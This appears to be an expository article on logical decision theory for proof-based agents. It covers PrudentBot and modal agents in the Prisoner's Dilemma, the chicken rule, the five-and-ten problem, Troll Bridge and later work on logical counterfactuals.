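The paper's solution is PrudentBot:

```
PrudentBot(Y):
    if PA proves that Y cooperates with PrudentBot
       and PA+1 proves that Y defects against DefectBot:
        cooperate
    otherwise, defect
```

PrudentBot cooperates with the original FairBot for the following reasons:

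1. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, as in the repair of Masquerade. PA can check that proof, so it knows that FairBot meets PrudentBot's second condition.
2. PA can therefore prove that PrudentBot cooperates if there is a PA proof that FairBot does. By FairBot's definition, the reverse also holds.
3. These two statements form a Löbian cycle, so both programs cooperate.

Two copies of PrudentBot cooperate by the same argument, because PA+1 can also prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, which fails the second condition because it cooperates with DefectBot. If the proof systems are sound, PrudentBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, because it cooperates only if it has proved that the opponent will cooperate.

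PrudentBot avoids the August flaw because it doesn't compare masks, so its opponent never has to prove that no better mask exists. The argument only has to show in PA that a certain proof exists, which can be done by checking the proof. Showing in PA that no such proof exists would require assuming that PA is consistent.

With the April payoffs, the programs get:

| Opponent | Original FairBot | Repaired Masquerade | PrudentBot |
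|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Original FairBot | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Its own copy | 10 | 10 | 10 |

PrudentBot needs the test against DefectBot to tell FairBot from CooperateBot, since it can prove that both cooperate with it. But the test also makes PrudentBot sensitive to the choice of proof system. If one PrudentBot uses PA and PA+1 while another uses PA+1 and PA+2, they defect against each other. PA+1 cannot prove that the stronger program defects against DefectBot, because that would require proving its own consistency.

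Mihaly Barasz, Marcello Herreshoff and their coauthors found PrudentBot with the help of software that Barasz and Herreshoff had written. The software works out how any two reasonably simple "modal agents" play against each other. Modal agents, which include Masquerade, are programs whose moves depend only on which statements about the players' moves are provable. LaVictoire explains that even within this class it is hard to say what an optimal program would be. One agent, TrollBot, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which sensibly defects against DefectBot. A given program also can't distinguish between opponents that differ only at levels of the ladder it never reaches, though the best reply to each may differ.

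In the Prisoner's Dilemma, PrudentBot does what orthonormal had wanted the April program to do. But the April program was also meant to find the best available deal in any game, and PrudentBot has no procedure for that. An actual implementation of TDT or UDT for programs that read each other's code was one of the things LaVictoire still hoped for.

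## Safeguards against spurious proofs, and the five-and-ten problem since 2012

In December 2011, four months before orthonormal's program, cousin_it published *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a formal model of UDT for one kind of idealised agent, and credited the basic idea to Nesov and himself. The agent still evaluates each action by working out what it would get if it took that action, an approach orthonormal later abandoned, but one extra rule stops spurious answers.

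### The chicken rule

The universe is a program U that contains the agent A. Both can call a halting oracle, and A has its own source code and U's. A uses the oracle only to learn what a formal system S, such as PA, can prove.

```
A():
    if S proves "A() is not a" for some action a, return a
    for each action a:
        find a payoff u such that S proves "if A() = a, then U() = u"
        (if some action has no such proof, give up)
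    return the action with the highest u
```

The first line is the chicken rule. Nesov had worked out an explicit version in April 2011. The rule is usually called "playing chicken with the universe", because the agent threatens to falsify any proof that it won't do something. If S is sound, the agent never has to carry out the threat.

In Newcomb's problem, action 1 is taking only the closed box and action 2 is taking both. U calls A twice, once to predict the choice and once to carry it out. Two lemmas show that A takes only the closed box.

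- **Lemma 1:** S proves that action 1 pays $1,000,000 and action 2 pays $1,000. Both facts follow from the code of U. If A() = 1, the closed box is full and A takes it. If A() = 2, the closed box is empty and A gets only the $1,000 in the open one. The proof never has to look inside A.
- **Lemma 2:** S proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose S proved that action 1 pays $42. It also proves that action 1 pays $1,000,000, and both statements can hold only if A() is not 1. So S proves that A() is not 1. The chicken rule then makes A return 1, and S has proved something false, which a sound system cannot do.

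cousin_it first wrote that a violation of Lemma 2 would make S inconsistent, and a reader pointed out that it would only make S unsound. A derivation in the comments shows why consistency is too weak an assumption. Let S be consistent but able to prove its own inconsistency, as PA is with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". Suppose A has two actions and checks a before b.

1. S proves that S proves everything, including "A() is not a".
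2. S therefore proves that the chicken rule makes A return a, and so that A does not return b.
3. Since S is consistent, it does not also prove "A() is not a". A moves on to b, finds the proof that it does not return b, and returns b.

This agent takes whichever action it checks second, regardless of the payoffs. In Newcomb's problem it would leave with $1,000 if it checked action 1 first.

### Fair problems

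The argument also applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents. S can prove that both make the same move, so cooperation yields 10 and defection yields 1. In the comments, the model's authors claimed success only for such "fair" problems, where easy proofs connect each action to a payoff. Against a different program, S may be unable to prove how the opponent's move depends on A's, and A gives up. Löbian cooperation could help with different programs, but it works by favouring one outcome in advance. For players with unequal payoffs, they had no solution.

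In March 2013 a LessWrong contributor found that even a trivial difference between the programs could prevent mutual cooperation. Suppose two agents both run the code above, but when applying the chicken rule, one checks defection first and the other checks cooperation first. Each cooperates with its own copy. They meet in a Prisoner's Dilemma where a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0.

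PA cannot rule out that PA is inconsistent. If it were, everything would have a proof, and each agent would make the move it checks first, so the defect-first agent would defect and the cooperate-first agent would cooperate. Anything PA proves must hold in that case too. The only payoff PA could prove for the defect-first agent's defection is therefore 5, and the only one it could prove for the cooperate-first agent's cooperation is 0. A proven payoff of 0 is no reason to cooperate, so the cooperate-first agent does not. If the defect-first agent had a proof for each of its moves, it would defect to get 5, but it cannot get 5 from an opponent that doesn't cooperate. It therefore lacks a proof for at least one move and gives up.

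cousin_it replied that the 2011 post had claimed the result only for identical agents. Another reader suggested dropping the chicken rule and taking the action with the highest provable lower bound on its payoff. That fails by Löb's theorem. If PA proved that the agent ends in an error, it could prove any lower bound for any action. There would then be no highest bound, and the agent would indeed end in an error.

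### When an agent knows its search order

The five-and-ten agent described earlier searched only for arguments in favour of the $5, which left open whether more even-handed agents are at risk. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answers this for agents that consult an oracle and have no explicit chicken rule. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order, asks the oracle whether PA proves that the action brings that payoff, and records the first payoff for which the answer is yes. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

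Benson-Tilsen assumes that the universe responds only to the agent's action and that PA can prove the true payoff of each action. The agent can then record a false payoff for an action only if PA proves that payoff as well as the true one, and so proves that the agent does not take the action. PA can then prove every payoff for that action, and the agent records whichever one it asks about first.

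Suppose the agent begins with $5 when it evaluates the $5 bill, and with $0 when it evaluates the $10 bill.

1. If PA proves that the agent does not take the $10, the agent records $0 for it.
2. The agent records $5 for the other bill, so it takes the $5.
3. Thus if PA proves that the agent does not take the $10, it does not take it. PA can carry out this reasoning from the code.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent does not take the $10, and the agent takes the $5.

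Benson-Tilsen proved that the agent's choice depends only on the true payoffs and the first payoff it tries for each action. With two actions and no ties, the agent takes the worse one exactly when the first payoff it tries for the better action is lower than both the worse action's true payoff and the first payoff it tries for the worse action.

| First payoff tried for the $5 bill | First payoff tried for the $10 bill | Bill taken |
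|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0 | $5 |
| $20 | $0 | $5 |
| $0 | $20 | $10 |
| $20 | $20 | $10 |

An agent can protect itself by starting every search with the highest possible payoff, or with an infinite one. If PA proved that it would not take some action, the agent would record that enormous payoff and act on it, and PA would turn out to be unsound. This has the same effect as the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen concludes that no other search order guarantees the best result for every set of payoffs. Any lower starting point leaves room for a universe in which the agent ignores its best action. (The proof assumes that payoffs can go higher still, so it doesn't cover games with only two possible payoffs.)

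The conclusion is about search orders, and a different kind of agent might not need the rule. Benson-Tilsen notes that in this simple universe the agent could get correct answers by working out what other programs would earn, which is close to orthonormal's substitution. But the paper is meant to help explain agents that can recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction, and such agents have to reason about their own output. The paper cites cousin_it's model but none of orthonormal's posts.

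### Objections to the rule

Benson-Tilsen was not satisfied with the chicken rule either, because an agent that follows it seems to sabotage its knowledge of itself. An agent that could rewrite its own code might delete the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities, which have to work out what to expect from an action they are certain they won't take.

Nesov defended the rule in the comments under Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), an instalment of the online version of *Embedded Agency*. Another commenter could not see how an agent could act against what its own algorithm does. Nesov answered that an agent that is still deliberating does not know whether the situation it is reasoning about is real. If it encounters a prediction that it will take the $5, it can make that situation impossible by taking the $10.

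*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* raises a different objection, based on facts correlated with the choice. Suppose an agent always pictures a number just before choosing it, and a brain scan proves that it will picture only 5. It is also provable that the agent pictures 10 if it takes the $10. Assuming that it takes the $10 then leads to a contradiction, from which any claim about the payoff follows. This reasoning doesn't require first proving which bill the agent takes, so the rule seems never to apply. A perfect predictor could cause the same problem.

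This objection doesn't work against the oracle model. The two facts about pictures together imply that the agent does not take the $10, so if S proves both, it also proves that consequence, and the oracle reports it. Garrabrant pointed out in the 2018 comments that the rule was designed for a system that proves everything its theorems imply. The objection does apply to a limited theorem prover, which might prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without ever proving "I take the $5". The post is still right to complain more broadly that the rule is a hack, because it blocks one contradiction without explaining how to construct counterfactuals.

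### Five-and-ten restated, and Troll Bridge

In the same comments, Demski explains five-and-ten by starting with a person who knows they will take the $10. Asked what would happen if they took the $5, they might give an absurd answer, such as that they would have to be blind. This does no harm, because they take the $10 anyway. The agent in five-and-ten is in the reverse position, and it keeps taking the $5 because of its absurd prediction about the $10. *Embedded Agency* contrasts agents that have to reason about themselves in this way with "dualistic" agents such as AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that stands outside its environment.

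A commenter suggested giving every action a tiny chance of happening, so that no action is impossible. Garrabrant replied with a case in which an agent and its twin have the same code, face the same choice, and get nothing if they choose differently. If the agent can prove through Löb's theorem that its twin takes the $5, taking the $10 looks worthless, even if the agent is uncertain about its own action. The commenter answered that the twin's choice would have to be uncertain as well.

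Demski, who credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a harder case in *Troll Bridge*. An agent can cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In the purely logical version, the troll blows it up if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth +10, being blown up is worth −10, and staying off the bridge is worth 0. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and stays off by default. This design avoids spurious proofs in problems like five-and-ten.

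The agent can nevertheless reason as follows in PA:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing leads to +10 or to 0. PA has then proved two different payoffs for an action that the agent demonstrably takes, so PA is inconsistent.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
4. So if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10.
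5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and the agent stays off the bridge.

Staying off the bridge is defensible here, since the agent cannot prove that PA is consistent, though Demski objects to the agent's reasoning. The agent ought to be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain that the bridge would explode, as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing. One reader thought it sounded sane for the agent to reason that if it crossed, it would have proved its own consistency and so would be inconsistent. Demski replied that if a chess player assumes a move would be a sign of madness before working out where it leads, the player may avoid it only because it looks mad.

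The version with probabilities is more damaging because the agent makes a plain mistake. It gives probability 0 to anything it can refute, and it follows a chicken rule that makes it cross if the probability that it crosses is 0. Otherwise it maximises expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. If the agent had proved that crossing leads to −10, only the rule could make it cross, and the bridge would explode. By Löb's theorem, the agent is again certain that crossing leads to an explosion. It would refuse to cross even if the loss from the explosion were only 0.000001, and it never weighs that loss against the chance of gaining 10.

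Random exploration doesn't solve this if the troll also punishes the agent for crossing at random. Demski says that a learning agent could cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop crossing, but omits the derivation. A reader objected that Löb's theorem does not apply to an agent that can prove only finitely many things. Bounded forms of the theorem weaken this objection, though they would have to apply to the particular agent.

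Eisenstat's example originally targeted another repair, which judges counterfactuals by proof length. Readers had suggested a similar rule in 2011, under which an agent would ignore "if P, then Q" when the easiest way to prove it is to refute P. cousin_it replied that altering the proof system to make some proofs longer could create new Löbian traps. Demski faces a dilemma, because an agent without the chicken rule is open to ordinary spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls.

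### A gap in the theory, or the wrong "if"

Some people think the difficulty comes entirely from the choice of conditional. *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* proposes a different formal framework for such decisions. A commenter on it argued that spurious counterfactuals appear only because people use the "if" of logic in place of the "if" in "what would happen if". The commenter added that almost any other formalism would avoid them, so avoiding them is not a strong argument for a new one.

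The proposal's author replied that the standard decision theories have related problems. Evidential decision theory values an action by what the agent should expect given that action. If the agent is certain to take the $5, its expectation for taking the $10 is undefined. Under causal decision theory, the agent gets an answer by imagining a physically impossible event, which would go wrong if a demon destroyed the universe whenever anything broke the laws of physics. The commenter conceded that the problem was broader than they had realised, but still thought it was hard only for particular systems.

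In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein argue that decision theory needs an account of counterpossibles, which are conditionals with a logically impossible "if" part. A conditional that begins "if this program returned b" is a counterpossible when the program is deterministic and returns a. Soares and Fallenstein try one account based on graphical models and another based on proof search.

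Mathematicians already seem to tell true counterpossibles from false ones. *Counterpossibles in Science* (Jenny 2018) gives an example from computability theory. No algorithm can decide which formulas of logic are valid. If one could, another algorithm could decide which programs halt. But it would be false to say that an algorithm could then also decide every truth of arithmetic. Both claims are true under the material conditional and under the orthodox theory of counterfactuals. Jenny's examples are evidence that a finer distinction exists, but an agent would still need a way to apply it to its own actions.

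Functional decision theory, a successor to TDT, depends on such an account. Kocurek points out in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that the theory's proponents, including Levinstein and Soares (2020) in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, admit they lack a satisfactory one. The LessWrong wiki entry *5-and-10*, last edited in March 2026, still describes the problem as one of constructing a theory of logical counterfactuals.

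The material conditional is the source of the vacuous truths in five-and-ten. People used it because it lets an agent discover that a copy or a predictor will match it, by proving what follows from its own output. A replacement has to specify which other facts change along with the action. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) proposes comparing only consistent situations, and its author suggests reaching them by erasing some of what is known about the agent. Demski replied that this leaves open what to erase, which is most of the original problem.

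### Proposals since 2022

In 2023 a LessWrong writer independently rediscovered the chicken rule, in a form that needs no oracle. For each action, the program searches through proofs in order of length until it finds one that establishes the action's payoff. If it finds a proof that it won't take the action, it immediately takes that action. If the shortest proof of the payoff has length n, then PA has no proof of length n or less that the agent won't take the action. Otherwise the program would take the action, PA could prove this by tracing the finite computation, and PA would be inconsistent. This guarantee therefore requires only consistency, whereas cousin_it's required soundness.

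The program therefore cannot derive a false payoff for an action by first proving that it won't take that action. orthonormal did not claim to have excluded every spurious counterfactual, since one might have a short proof of some other kind. When Nesov identified the idea as the chicken rule, orthonormal added a note saying so.

*A Possible Resolution To Spurious Counterfactuals* starts from the account in *Embedded Agency*. It argues that uncertainty does little to help, and that an agent should not infer an action's value from the fact that it would have chosen that action. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic. Löb's theorem follows from three standard principles about knowledge or provability and self-referential sentences, and the paper presents two weaker logics that avoid the theorem. An agent reasoning in one of these logics could not use the Löbian step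 in the five-and-ten proof, but it would also lose the standard argument that two copies of FairBot cooperate.

More recent work bears on spurious proofs less directly. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents preserve their properties over time. They use agents that maximise expected utility because Löb's theorem had obstructed work on agents that require proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* still studies proof-based agents and checks its results in the proof assistant Lean. Its main example, DupocBot, is a FairBot with a limit on proof length. Like orthonormal's sanity check, DupocBot looks for a proof of a plain statement about the opponent's move, so spurious counterfactuals cannot mislead it.
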